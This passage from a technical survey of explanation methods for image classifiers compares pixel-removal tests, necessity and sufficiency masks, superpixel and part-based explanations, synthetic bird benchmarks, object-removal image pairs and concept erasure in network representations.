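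That number can be one. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for a single pixel position and colour that would change the label. Their method started with 400 random candidates and improved them over up to 100 rounds, using only the network's output probabilities. It succeeded for 22.6 to 35.2% of the standard CIFAR-10 test images, depending on which of three networks they attacked, and for 63.5 to 72.9% on a second version of the test set that includes blurred, rotated and otherwise altered pictures. On AlexNet, it succeeded for 16% of ImageNet photographs, each of which had 51,529 pixels. These networks are old and the rates may be very different for current ones, but the logical problem arises for any image with such a pixel.

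Suppose turning one pixel of sky bright yellow changes "ship" to "airplane". That pixel is a contrastive explanation by itself. It also belongs to every abductive explanation of "ship", because every abductive explanation shares at least one pixel with every contrastive one. Yet painting the pixel grey might have no effect. The yellow added evidence for another class, and nothing suggests that the original blue was evidence for a ship.

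Izza and Marques-Silva see the link as an advantage because programs that search for adversarial examples can also compute formal explanations. They also describe how to limit the problem by allowing only changes of up to ε, as in the verified explanations discussed earlier. The duality between the two kinds of explanation still holds under this limit.

The explanation depends on ε, the most an input may change. One of their small classifiers switches from class 0 to class 1 when its first input rises above about 0.695. If that input is 0 and ε is 0.5, no allowed change can alter the label, so no input needs to be fixed. If ε is 0.7, that input becomes both the contrastive and the abductive explanation. Changes within a small ε also don't remove the content of a photograph's pixels.

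Another option is to allow large changes but only realistic ones, which requires a model of what photographs can contain. Using one fixed fill avoids the search for a harmful colour, but the result then depends on the fill.

### A new label may be a close relative

Even with a fixed fill, a changed label doesn't show how much the classifier has lost. Kelly and Chockler examined this by recording which class a network predicted once the pixels that supported its original label were removed. They tested ResNet-50, the smaller MobileNet, and the vision transformer Swin-T. The photographs came from Pascal VOC 2012, about 4,000 ImageNet validation images, and ECSSD, a collection of complex scenes.

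For each photograph, they ranked the pixels with ReX and added them to the set in that order until the set passed both tests. They replaced hidden pixels with zeros. In the main experiments, the kept pixels had to produce at least the original confidence. The procedure took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet-50 and MobileNet, and about 16 seconds for Swin-T.

ImageNet arranges its categories in a hierarchy from broad to narrow, so the researchers could count the steps on the shortest path between the old class and the new one. Two categories directly under the same heading are two steps apart, and the maximum was 24. Most of the distances were not large, and their distribution was very similar for all three networks and all three collections.

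In one photograph, ResNet-50 recognised a colobus monkey. Without the selected pixels, which included the muzzle, it labelled the picture "guenon", another monkey. The ladybug from the earlier examples became a "leaf beetle". MobileNet, however, switched to an unrelated label. It wrongly labelled a Pascal VOC photograph "ox" with a confidence of 0.29, then chose "moped" with 0.13 after the removal. Kelly and Chockler suggest that the original mistake may explain this odd result.

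A test that checks only whether the label changed counts a switch from "colobus" to "guenon", another monkey, the same as a switch to "moped". Suppose a network gives a photograph 0.50 for "colobus" and 0.30 for "guenon", and hiding the muzzle changes these scores to 0.35 and 0.40. The label has changed, but the combined score for the two monkeys has fallen only from 0.80 to 0.75. The muzzle was necessary for the network to choose "colobus" over "guenon", but it had little effect on whether the network recognised a monkey.

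That can still be what someone wants to know. For a zoologist who asks why the picture shows a colobus and not a guenon, the muzzle is a useful answer. The test is much more informative when the report includes the new class, as Kelly and Chockler's does. Someone interested in the broader category can add up the scores of all the monkey classes and find which pixels must be hidden before the total falls.

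Kelly and Chockler also point out that the pixels whose removal undoes a label may not overlap at all with the pixels that produce it. In the example of the ladybug that became an "adolescent newt", hiding everything outside the "newt" pixels undoes the label "ladybug", even though the pixels that were enough for "ladybug" are still visible.

The sizes of the sets are also a problem. Kelly and Chockler compared ReX's ranking with those of LIME and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in a late layer of the network to highlight regions. The table gives the average set sizes as a share of the image. The last column is for sets that passed both tests and matched the original confidence to four decimal places.

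| Ranking | Sufficient set | Set matching the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% on ResNet-50, 61% on Swin-T | 59% |

ReX's sufficient sets contained 2,173 pixels on average and LIME's about 7,037. But matching the network's confidence on the whole image took more than half the pixels with every ranking, and 82% of them for the washbasin photograph. For that photograph, the sufficient set had already produced a higher confidence than the whole image, so the additional pixels only brought the confidence back down. The network also labelled those additional pixels "washbasin" when given them alone.

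Kelly and Chockler take the similar figures in the last column as a sign that all three rankings work well. The figures might also be similar because almost any ranking has to restore about half of a picture to match the confidence so precisely. A comparison with a random ranking would help to settle this. Either way, a set that covers half the picture does little to show where the important content is.

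### High scores for unreadable maps

*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* challenges the use of pixel removal to test explanations. It uses a method called SHAPE to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion, even though people mostly can't interpret them.

SHAPE starts from 6,000 random grids of 7 by 7 cells, in which each cell has a 10% chance of being visible. It enlarges each grid to the size of the image, with smooth transitions between cells, and uses it as a mask. A pixel's score is the average change in the class probability over the masks that hide it. RISE instead scores a pixel by the average probability over the masks that show it. The researchers present SHAPE's scores as measures of necessity and RISE's as measures of sufficiency.

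They tested the maps on three networks using randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. Higher scores are better for insertion and lower scores are better for deletion. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM.

| Method | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-101 | Insertion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-101 | Deletion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.684 | 0.687 | 0.614 | 0.223 | 0.174 | 0.118 |
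| Grad-CAM++ | 0.712 | 0.701 | 0.642 | 0.209 | 0.166 | 0.134 |
| RISE | 0.769 | 0.788 | 0.755 | 0.091 | 0.150 | 0.099 |
| SHAPE | 0.771 | 0.844 | 0.731 | 0.104 | 0.088 | 0.101 |

SHAPE beat both versions of Grad-CAM in all six columns and RISE in three. For a photograph of a rooster, SHAPE's deletion area was 77% lower than Grad-CAM's and its insertion area almost 50% higher. But Grad-CAM's map of the rooster was much easier to understand. Many of SHAPE's maps were blotches spread over the whole picture. The researchers conclude that evaluation needs human judgement until someone finds a metric that matches it.

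SHAPE and RISE are more alike than this description suggests. Let p be the chance that a pixel is visible, V the average score over the masks that show it, and H the average over the masks that hide it. The average over all masks is

p × V + (1 − p) × H

and it is the same for every pixel. A pixel with a higher V must therefore have a lower H. RISE ranks pixels by V, while SHAPE ranks them by how far H falls below the score of the whole image. If both used the same masks, and hiding pixels never raised the score above the original, they would produce the same ranking apart from sampling noise. This kind of random masking can't separate necessity from sufficiency. SHAPE's maps probably look different from RISE's because its masks hide nine tenths of the picture, so that it tests the loss of each pixel in an image that is already almost empty.

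The experiment shows that a map can have a good removal score and still be unreadable. It may not show anything wrong with the scores themselves. The researchers judged readability by looking at examples, and they accept that SHAPE's maps are faithful to the network. Someone who wants to know what the network responds to, however strange, could say that SHAPE deserves its scores. The result is a much bigger problem for anyone who uses those scores to choose explanations for a doctor or a driver.

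### Sufficient and necessary masks compared

Necessity tests can also reveal evidence that sufficiency tests leave out, as *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* shows on brain scans and faces. It uses the gaps described earlier, under which a sufficient mask should nearly reproduce the original output, and hiding a necessary mask should bring the output close to its uninformed average.

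The scans came from a public collection of 752,803 images, in which specialists had marked the presence and type of bleeding. For each scan, the researchers adjusted a mask over 1,000 steps to make the chosen gap small, with penalties for large or ragged masks. They filled hidden pixels with values from the average training image. For a ResNet-18, the sufficient masks covered one or two haemorrhages in a scan but never all of them, while the necessary masks covered at least part of every haemorrhage. In one scan with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient mask marked only the left side and the necessary mask marked both.

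The best reply to the complaint about redundancy is that a necessary set must include both haemorrhages when either one is enough for the diagnosis. A sufficient set can leave one out, so a doctor who saw only the sufficient mask might think that the classifier had missed that haemorrhage.

For the same scan, whether the haemorrhages count as necessary depends on how "undoing" the prediction is defined. With all of them hidden, the network's output was about 0.64, the same as for the average image alone. At a threshold of 0.5 the network would still report bleeding, so a test that requires the label to change would find the haemorrhages unnecessary. The paper's definition counts them as necessary because the output fell to the level the network gives with no information from the scan. An output of 0.64 for the average image alone also suggests that this fill is not neutral.

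The researchers also applied four common attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, to 20 scans. Many of the maps contained small sufficient sets if the cut-off was low enough, but none contained necessary sets. Only the masks trained for necessity, or for both sufficiency and necessity, contained necessary sets.

For the faces, they trained a ResNet-18 to detect smiles in 30,000 celebrity portraits, with about 94% accuracy. A second network learned to draw the masks. The sufficient masks covered only the smile, while the necessary masks also covered the eyes and dimples. As an illustration, the researchers had an image generator repaint the hidden areas. The new faces still smiled when it repainted only the smile, but half of them no longer did when it repainted the whole necessary mask.

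The generator draws a smile whenever the surrounding cheeks and eyes suggest one, so these repainted faces show that the eyes carry information about the smile, but not that the classifier uses the eyes. The masks are better evidence of what the classifier uses, because the researchers trained them without the generator, using the average image as the fill.

*SUNY*, by Xuan, Deng and colleagues, shows necessity and sufficiency separately in a single coloured map. Its units are feature maps, the grids of numbers that a convolutional network's filters produce. SUNY enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph and uses it as a soft mask. The necessity value is the share of the class probability that disappears when the masked area is hidden, and the sufficiency value is the share that remains when only that area is visible. SUNY then uses Shapley values to divide credit among the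 most important feature maps.

For a VGG-16 network trained on 200 bird species, the sufficiency maps of several kingfishers highlighted the head and neck, which look similar throughout the family. The necessity maps highlighted the belly, whose markings distinguish the belted kingfisher from the ringed kingfisher. One belted kingfisher with a visible red belly got the label "ringed kingfisher", and its necessity map highlighted that belly. As with the colobus, the necessity test highlighted what separates close relatives. Xuan and colleagues base this interpretation on a handful of photographs. They could have checked it by keeping only the head and seeing whether the network's top predictions were all kingfishers.

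The deletion and insertion scores also suggest that the necessity and sufficiency maps contain different information. For all three networks on both image collections, the necessity map had the better deletion score and the sufficiency map had the better insertion score. The combined map scored better than either map on both measures. Wang and colleagues had found a similar division among older methods on 9,600 ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM was relatively good at ranking pixels by sufficiency and DeepLIFT at ranking them by necessity, but no method was clearly best at both.

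### Testing a suspicion

Hiding pixels is most useful when someone already suspects that the classifier relies on a particular part of the picture. Wang and colleagues give the example of a stop sign detector that may have learned to rely on the pole. The detector will miss signs that hang on a wall if the pole is necessary, and it may report a stop sign where there is only a pole if the pole is sufficient. They consider the missed signs more dangerous, which is a reason to test necessity first.

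A developer can hide the pole in a set of photographs and leave the signs visible. If the classifier stops detecting the signs, the developer should try a different fill and then hide other areas of the same size and shape. If the classifier misses the signs with every fill but still detects them when the other areas are hidden, it depends on the pole in those photographs. This test takes only a few runs per photograph. It also involves no search that could turn up an accidental pattern of pixels, because the developer chose the pole in advance.

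If the classifier still detects the signs, it doesn't need the pole, but it may still be using it as additional evidence. The idea of a contingency suggests a further test. The developer covers more and more of the sign until the classifier only just detects it, and then hides the pole as well. If the detection now fails, but doesn't fail when an equally large piece of background is hidden instead, the pole was contributing. Both tests require an outline of the pole, and the second also requires one of the sign.

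## Using regions, parts and objects as units

Every unit larger than a pixel needs an outline, which can come from a fixed grid, an algorithm, the classifier itself or a person. For example, hiding the pole of a stop sign requires an outline of the pole. If the outline splits a cue or merges it with its surroundings, later steps cannot fully correct the error, because the search can only keep or remove whole units.

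### Who draws the boundaries

| Unit | How it is made | What decides the boundary | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patch | Cut the picture into equal squares | The grid | Objects end up in pieces, and a small shift of the grid gives different pieces |
| Superpixel | Group neighbouring pixels of similar colour | Edges in colour | Plain areas break up, and small cues merge with their surroundings |
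| Activation segment | Group positions where the classifier computes similar numbers | The classifier, and the user's settings | The segments vary with the settings and from run to run |
| General segmentation mask | Ask a separate network to outline things | That network's training, and any list of names it receives | Masks overlap, repeat or leave things out |
| Annotated part | People outline and name the parts | The annotators and their word list | The work is slow, and a cue without a name has no unit |
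| Whole object | Join everything that belongs to one object | The idea of what counts as one object | The explanation can't show which part mattered |

Grid patches suit vision transformers, which cut every photograph into equal squares anyway. For other networks the grid is arbitrary.

Superpixels follow edges in colour whether or not the classifier uses them. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, give examples from STL-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. SLIC split the plain sea around a ship into something like a grid, while another common algorithm, Felzenszwalb, spent segments on details such as a car's door handle. The researchers propose to cluster the classifier's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute at each position:

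1. Run the photograph through the network and save the activations of several layers.
2. Enlarge each layer's grid to a common size, and rescale the numbers so that layers with many of them don't dominate.
3. Join the numbers from all the layers into one list per position.
4. Sort the positions into K groups with similar lists, using the k-means algorithm. Each connected patch within a group is a segment.

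In a photograph of a car with a person beside it, the segments that contained the person also contained the wheels. The researchers suggest that the network doesn't treat the person as relevant, since STL-10 has no class for people. But when the researchers raised K from 5 to 10, or kept K at 5 and added earlier layers, the person got a separate segment. So the lack of a separate segment is weak evidence that the network ignores something.

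Boubekki and colleagues also averaged attribution maps over the segments and checked how well the highlighted area matched the bird in photographs of 200 species. With Grad-CAM++, the share of boxes that overlapped the true box by at least 70% rose from 9.9% to 31.0% with activation segments, but only to 11.0% with SLIC. The activation segments evidently fit birds well, but this doesn't show that the classifier uses whole birds. In a removal test on 1,000 photographs, the two kinds of segment scored about the same.

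Masks from a general segmentation model look more objective than they are. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used SAM 3, a network that outlines whatever a text prompt names. A language model first listed the objects in each scene. They then removed duplicate masks and merged masks with the same name that lay less than 30 pixels apart, so that candles arranged in a heart became one unit. They also discarded any mask that covered more than 30% of the picture. The list of names and these rules therefore determined what counted as a unit.

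### Searching for small sets of regions

A search over a few dozen regions can examine many combinations of them, whereas pixel searches follow a single path. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* looks for sets of SLIC superpixels that keep more than 90% of the original score when the rest of the image is blurred. No smaller set within each one may also meet this threshold.

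The paper uses a beam search, which develops several candidates at once. A beam search usually starts by scoring every single region and keeping a fixed number of the best (the beam width). It then extends each of these by one region and again keeps the best. It saves any set that passes the threshold and continues with the others.

In the invented ship photograph, the beam width changes which sets the search finds. With a threshold of 80% instead of 90%, a set must score at least 0.736. Ship and harbour pass with 0.75, and water and harbour pass with 0.81. A search with a beam width of one keeps only the ship, the best single unit, so it finds ship and harbour but never tests water with harbour. With a width of two, it keeps the ship and the harbour and finds both pairs.

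Minimality is also easier to check for superpixels than for pixels. A set of five superpixels has only 30 smaller non-empty subsets, so a program can test them all. For one photograph of a bee-eater, the search found three different minimal sets for ResNet-50.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used sets of this kind to compare network designs, and also counted how many smaller subsets kept much of the score. Transformers and ConvNeXt networks tended to combine evidence from many patches and to lose confidence gradually as patches were removed. Older convolutional networks more often had several small sets of patches that were each enough for a confident classification.

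This seems to conflict with the earlier comparison of 15 networks, in which ConvNeXt had some of the smallest sufficient sets and the older Inception networks had the largest. The difference may be due to the criteria, since that comparison required only the right label, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured how much of the score remained. A network that loses confidence gradually can keep its label with very few pixels and still need many patches to reach 90% of its original score.

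A more basic problem with setting the threshold as a share of the original score is that almost any patches can pass when that score is low. Suppose a two-class network gives a scan 0.55 for "tumour" and gives a completely blurred copy 0.50. A 90% threshold is then 0.495, so the blurred copy passes with no patches visible. With many classes, a set of patches can also pass while another class scores higher. For the ladybug photograph, which scored 0.46, a set needs only 0.414. Two simple changes fix these problems: requiring the class to keep the highest score, and measuring the gain over the blurred picture instead of the raw score.

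### From one photograph to a whole class

A list of superpixels from one photograph means nothing for the next, because the segments differ. The same paper therefore translates superpixels into named parts, such as head, wing and beak:

1. People outline the parts in a small share of the photographs. For the collections of birds and cars, this was 15% of each class.
2. For each new photograph, the program finds a visually similar annotated one.
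3. It compares the centre of each superpixel with positions in the annotated photograph, using activations from several layers of a network and favouring matches that fit a consistent shift between the two pictures. The superpixel takes the name of the part it matches.
4. Each minimal set of superpixels becomes a set of part names, such as {head, wing, beak}.
5. The program picks the set of names that applies to the most photographs of the class, removes those photographs and repeats until none are left.

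The last step, a greedy set cover, yields a short list of rules, though not always the shortest possible. The researchers built the rules from 70% of the photographs in each class and measured how many of the remaining photographs the rules covered.

Errors in the names carry over into the rules. Across 158 ImageNet classes, the matching named 84% of the segments correctly. If the errors were independent, only about 60% of sets of three superpixels would have all three names right.

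The researchers also tried rules about position, such as "head above body". These covered more photographs than plain part rules on the bird and car collections, but fewer on ImageNet. High coverage is unsurprising for such a rule, since a bird's head is usually above its body. The researchers dropped relations involving the background because they considered them uninformative, which lowered coverage. Rules based on those relations would be the most interesting ones for someone looking for shortcuts.

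The paper concedes that the same rule may hold for several classes. The rule {head, wing, beak} could describe the sufficient regions for nearly any bird, so a rule that covers most bee-eaters may not explain why the network chose "bee-eater" over "kingfisher". One could check this by counting how often each rule also appears among the minimal sets for similar species.

### A guarantee that holds on average

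A fixed threshold doesn't tell the user how often such sets will keep the label on new photographs. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* sets its cut-off from data with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to limit the error rate on new ones. For superpixels, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside k images for calibration and compute an attribution map for each.
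2. Find each image's own cut-off. This is the highest score at which the superpixels with enough pixels above it still produce the original label when zeros fill the rest.
3. Choose the highest common cut-off σ for which

(number of images whose own cut-off is at least σ, plus 1) / (k + 1) ≥ 1 − ε

4. Apply σ to the attribution map of every new image.

With 99 calibration images and a target of 95%, at least 94 of the images must have an individual cut-off of σ or higher.

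If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the chance that a new image needs a lower cut-off than σ is about ε. This is an average over images, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular image. It also applies only to one fill, zero, which is the average colour of the training set because the images are standardised. The test never puts other content outside the kept region, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that the region is sufficient whatever information the rest of the image contains.

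The method can also fail when the classifier isn't monotone. If an image's own cut-off is above σ, the method keeps the set of superpixels that worked for that image and adds more, which can cause the classifier to stop assigning the label. The paper's proof bounds the chance of leaving out a needed feature but doesn't cover this case.

The table gives results on test images for FastSHAP, a network that estimates Shapley values quickly, at a target of 95%.

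| Dataset | Area kept, superpixels | Label kept, superpixels | Area kept, pixels | Label kept, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals-10 | 24% | 93.0% | 30% | 86.9% |
| Dogs and Cats | 36% | 94.9% | 19% | 88.7% |
| Imagenette | 37% | 96.0% | 37% | 84.8% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 57% | 90.5% | 82% | 87.6% |
| Flowers 102 | 95% | 92.7% | nearly 100% | 98.1% |

The superpixel version comes much closer to its target than the pixel version does on the first four datasets, though it reaches 95% only on Imagenette. This may be because scattered pixels on a plain fill make the network less monotone than whole regions do, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

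The method roughly controls how often the label stays the same, but it doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. On the flower photographs, it kept almost the whole picture. With KernelSHAP, a slower way to estimate Shapley values, the superpixel version kept about 95% of the image on all five datasets. Users can get smaller regions by letting the label change more often. On Animals-10, lowering the target for unchanged labels from 99% to 85% reduced the area kept with FastSHAP from 49% to 14%, and the label then stayed the same in 84% of cases.

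### When the segments hide a shortcut

LIME depends on its segments more than most methods because they become the variables of a statistical model. It shows the classifier many copies of a picture with random segments covered and fits

score ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

where z_i is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is covered. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The weights w_i are the explanation, so if a cue shares its segment with blank paper, the two can only get a joint weight.

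*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* tested how much this matters for scanned pages. The researchers used a ResNet-50 classifier trained to sort scans into 16 types and explained its answers for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two superpixel algorithms with text boxes from a character-recognition program and with plain grids.

The table shows some of the results. Agreement is the average rank correlation between repeated runs of LIME on the same page, and fit is the share of the variation in scores that LIME's linear model captures. Lower is better only for deletion.

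| Segments | Agreement | Fit | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 by 4 grid, no text boxes | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, with the rest of the page as one unit | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes, with the rest in a 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

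The researchers credit the better results to segments that match the structure of a document. This can't be the whole reason, because the plain 4 by 4 grid ignores the text and still has the highest agreement. With that grid, LIME has only 16 weights to estimate, so it needs fewer altered copies to get a stable answer. Agreement also fell steadily as the researchers divided the rest of the page more finely.

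The insertion and deletion scores also need careful interpretation. Treating the rest of the page as a single extra unit lowers the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18, even though the text boxes are the same. Covering that unit blackens most of the page, so the result no longer looks like a scan. Much of the apparent advantage of text boxes may therefore depend on how the test treats the blank paper.

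The evidence about shortcuts is more useful in practice. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes specific to their type, and earlier research found that covering the codes considerably reduces classifiers' accuracy. On 15 of the 60 pages examined in the new study, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first. LIME with SLIC put the code among its top five segments on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, so a person reading the explanation would not have noticed it.

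The comparison favours text boxes somewhat, because the researchers selected the 15 pages on which text boxes had already found the code. They could have settled whether the classifier relied on the code by covering it on each page and checking whether the label changed. It is still plausible that text boxes isolate the code better, because a code is a thin strip of ink and SLIC merges it with the paper around it.

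### Birds that can lose a beak

Even with better outlines, it is unclear what should replace a removed unit. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided this problem by building their own dataset. A graphics program draws cartoon-like birds from a neutral body and five parts, with 4 types of beak, 6 of wings, 4 of feet, 3 of eyes and 9 of tail, which allow 2,592 combinations. The researchers chose 50 of these at random as species and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

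To remove a beak, the program draws the same scene again without it, so no patch or outline remains. A network trained only on complete birds could still give unreliable outputs for a bird without a beak. In half of the training images, the researchers therefore removed a random number of the bird's five parts, from none to all. The training label for each of these images assigned equal probability to every species that had all the remaining parts.

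They scored explanations with several checks, including these:

- The preservation check removes every part that the explanation does not mark as important. It gives the share of images that keep their label.
- The deletion check removes the parts that the explanation marks as important. It gives the share of images whose label changes.
- The single-deletion check removes each part alone and ranks the five parts by how far the raw class score falls. It compares this ranking with the explanation's ranking and rescales the correlation so that 1 is perfect agreement, 0.5 is no relation and 0 is the reverse order.

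The first two checks correspond to sufficiency and necessity. An explanation that marked all five parts would do very well on both, so Hesse and colleagues added a score that falls when an explanation marks parts the network doesn't need.

For attribution maps, a part counted as important if the pixel scores inside it added up to a large enough share of the total. The table shows some of the 24 combinations of network and method. BagNet is a network that scores small patches separately and adds up the results.

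| Network | Method | Preservation | Deletion | Single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| VGG-16 | LIME | 0.88 | 0.90 | not defined |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50 | LIME | 0.94 | 0.92 | not defined |
| BagNet | Built-in map | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

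Most of these methods found a sufficient set of parts fairly reliably but were much worse at ranking them. Grad-CAM's score of 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.1. It was among the best methods on VGG-16, so a good result on one network is weak evidence of a good result on another.

Low correlations with the single-deletion ranking may reflect a poor ranking as well as poor explanations. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking treats the network as if it processed each part separately. Redundant parts therefore look unimportant, and redundancy is likely in this dataset. Because its 50 species are drawn from 2,592 combinations, there is only about a 6% chance that some other species differs from a given one only in its beak, so most birds remain identifiable without a beak.

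ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing its patches with stored patches from the training images. The original FunnyBirds study gave ProtoPNet's explanations a single-deletion score of 0.24 and concluded that they reflect the importance of parts poorly. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, later objected that the benchmark had turned the network's matches into rectangles, which could cover almost the whole bird, but had scored other methods on detailed maps. They also found an error in the published code.

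| Check | Original code | Corrected code, rectangles | Corrected code, detailed maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Single deletion | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Most of the change comes from correcting the error. The final score of 0.83 is higher than the best single-deletion score in the original study, 0.79. The preservation and deletion scores fell with detailed maps because the rectangles had marked too many parts as important. Even when the parts are known and can be removed cleanly, researchers still have to choose how to convert an explanation into parts, and that choice can change the ranking of methods.

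Hesse and colleagues accept that their birds don't represent natural images, though they report that textured parts and real backgrounds made little difference to the results. Their approach is also difficult to copy with an ordinary bird classifier, which has seen few birds without beaks in training. Retraining it on edited birds would produce a different classifier.

### Taking an object out of a photograph

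Whole objects are easier to remove realistically, because any large collection of photographs includes streets without cars and beaches without umbrellas. A well-edited photograph can therefore resemble the images the classifier was trained on. To test whether an object is necessary for the label, one can remove it, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the label changes.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, created a set of image pairs for such tests, called synCOCO. They started from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects:

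1. For each photograph, choose the kind of object with the fewest instances. If there is a tie, choose the one that covers the largest area.
2. Give the photograph to the image generator FLUX.2 with a fixed instruction to remove every instance of that object.
3. Check with an automatic classifier that the object is gone.
4. Inspect every remaining pair by hand.

Removing every instance matters because the classifier could still output "car" if a single car is left in a street. Choosing the rarest object makes the editing easier, but the pairs then contain few crowds or rows of parked cars.

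Klotz and colleagues made a second set of image pairs, synCUB, in which the generator changes one property of a bird, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. A reference photograph shows the generator the desired property, while the bird's pose and background should stay the same. These pairs can test a property without removing the part of the image where it appears, which no choice of regions can do. The researchers built both sets to evaluate concepts found inside networks, but the pairs could also test an image classifier.

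An image generator may change more than requested, for example by altering the colours or redrawing a neighbouring object, and it can leave a shadow behind. The classifier check and the inspection in synCOCO mainly catch failed removals. Klotz and colleagues also tested for side effects by checking internal features they had matched to properties the edit should not affect. These features stayed stable, which makes large unwanted changes less likely but doesn't rule out changes that none of the features represent.

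Wen and colleagues limited the edits more directly by giving the generator a mask for each object, slightly enlarged so that no rim remained. They recruited 14 people to check that the objects were gone, and excluding the failures left 307 scenes and 1,306 edited versions. They used these to test vision-language models, which describe pictures in words. For each edited version, they measured how much the description differed from that of the original scene, and they treated the object whose removal changed the description most as the most important.

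Descriptions were collected from 227 people in the same way, and no one saw two versions of the same scene. Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, whereas the 19 models agreed with people in 57 to 65%. The size of the removed object affected the models' descriptions more than people's. Further analyses suggested that editing artefacts didn't cause the gap.

Removing an object doesn't always show whether a model used it. In one scene, the generator removed a fishing rod, and people reinterpreted the remaining equipment as rubbish. Some models still inferred the fishing from other cues or described the rod as if it were there. As with the stop sign's pole, those models may have used the rod when it was visible, even though they didn't need it.

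Anyone using such pairs on a classifier can add two controls. The first is to paste the original pixels back everywhere outside the enlarged mask, so that the generator can't change the rest of the scene. The second is to remove an unrelated object of similar size and compare the effects, as in the pole test.

In the ship example, removing the ship would be the most revealing edit. The classifier would still return "ship" with a score of 0.81, which would show that it relies on the water and the harbour. The effect of the water is harder to test. Wen and colleagues excluded sky, sea, walls and ground from their list of objects because removing such large areas tends to make the generator invent new content. A harbour without water has no obvious appearance, so the editor would have to replace the water with something else, and the classifier would respond to that as well.

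## Using concepts inside the network as units

The units of an explanation can be concepts inside the network, such as "sea" or "striped", instead of parts of the picture. Removing a concept means editing the numbers that the network has computed from the photograph. This avoids a problem with editing the photograph itself, where taking the water out of a harbour means putting something else in its place. The difficulty is finding the numbers that represent "sea" and changing them without changing anything else.

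Canizales and colleagues split each classifier into two parts. An encoder turns the photograph into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its representation, and a head turns the representation into a class. A concept vector is a direction in the space of representations, along which the representation moves as the concept becomes more prominent. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store properties as directions. The strength of a concept in a photograph is the cosine of the angle between the concept vector and the representation, which ranges from −1 to 1. A negative strength means that the representation points away from the concept, so an explanation can also include the absence of flight or of animals.

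### Where concept vectors come from

Early methods needed example pictures. TCAV (Kim et al., 2018) trains a simple classifier to separate the network's representations of, for example, striped and unstriped pictures, and takes the direction between the two groups as the concept vector. It then measures how sensitive a class score is to a small step in that direction. This sensitivity doesn't show whether the concept is necessary or sufficient.

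ACE (2019) finds concepts without hand-picked examples. It cuts photographs of a class into segments, groups the segments that the network represents similarly, and treats each group as a concept. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) object that such generic segments can mix different features into one concept. Someone also has to look at each group to work out what it shows.

Canizales and colleagues instead build concepts from words, so no one has to label any pictures. They use CLIP, a pair of networks trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors (lists of numbers). For the concept "harbour", they put the word into dozens of captions, such as "a blurry photo of a harbour", run these through CLIP's text network and average the resulting vectors. Text and image vectors still occupy somewhat separate regions of CLIP's space, so the researchers subtract the average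 text vector from each concept's vector and the average image vector from each photograph's vector.

To explain another network, such as ResNet18, the method translates that network's representation z into CLIP's space with a linear map, Wz + d. It fits the matrix W and vector d so that the translated representations of the training images are as close as possible to CLIP's representations of the same images. A second map, fitted in the opposite direction, translates the edited representation back, and the network's original head then classifies it.

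### Three ways to erase a concept

Erasing one concept can change the scores of others because concept vectors overlap. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, (1, 0.5), with "harbour" in the direction (1, 0) and "sea" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the representation by each direction, number by number, and adding the results gives both concepts a score of 1. Subtracting the harbour part leaves (0, 0.5), which reduces the harbour score to 0 but also lowers the sea score to 0.4.

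Canizales and colleagues propose an erasure method called Ortho, which sets the erased scores to zero, keeps all the other scores as they were, and otherwise changes the representation as little as possible. If the columns of C are the concept vectors and t lists the scores wanted after the erasure, the new representation is

r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t), with G = CᵀC

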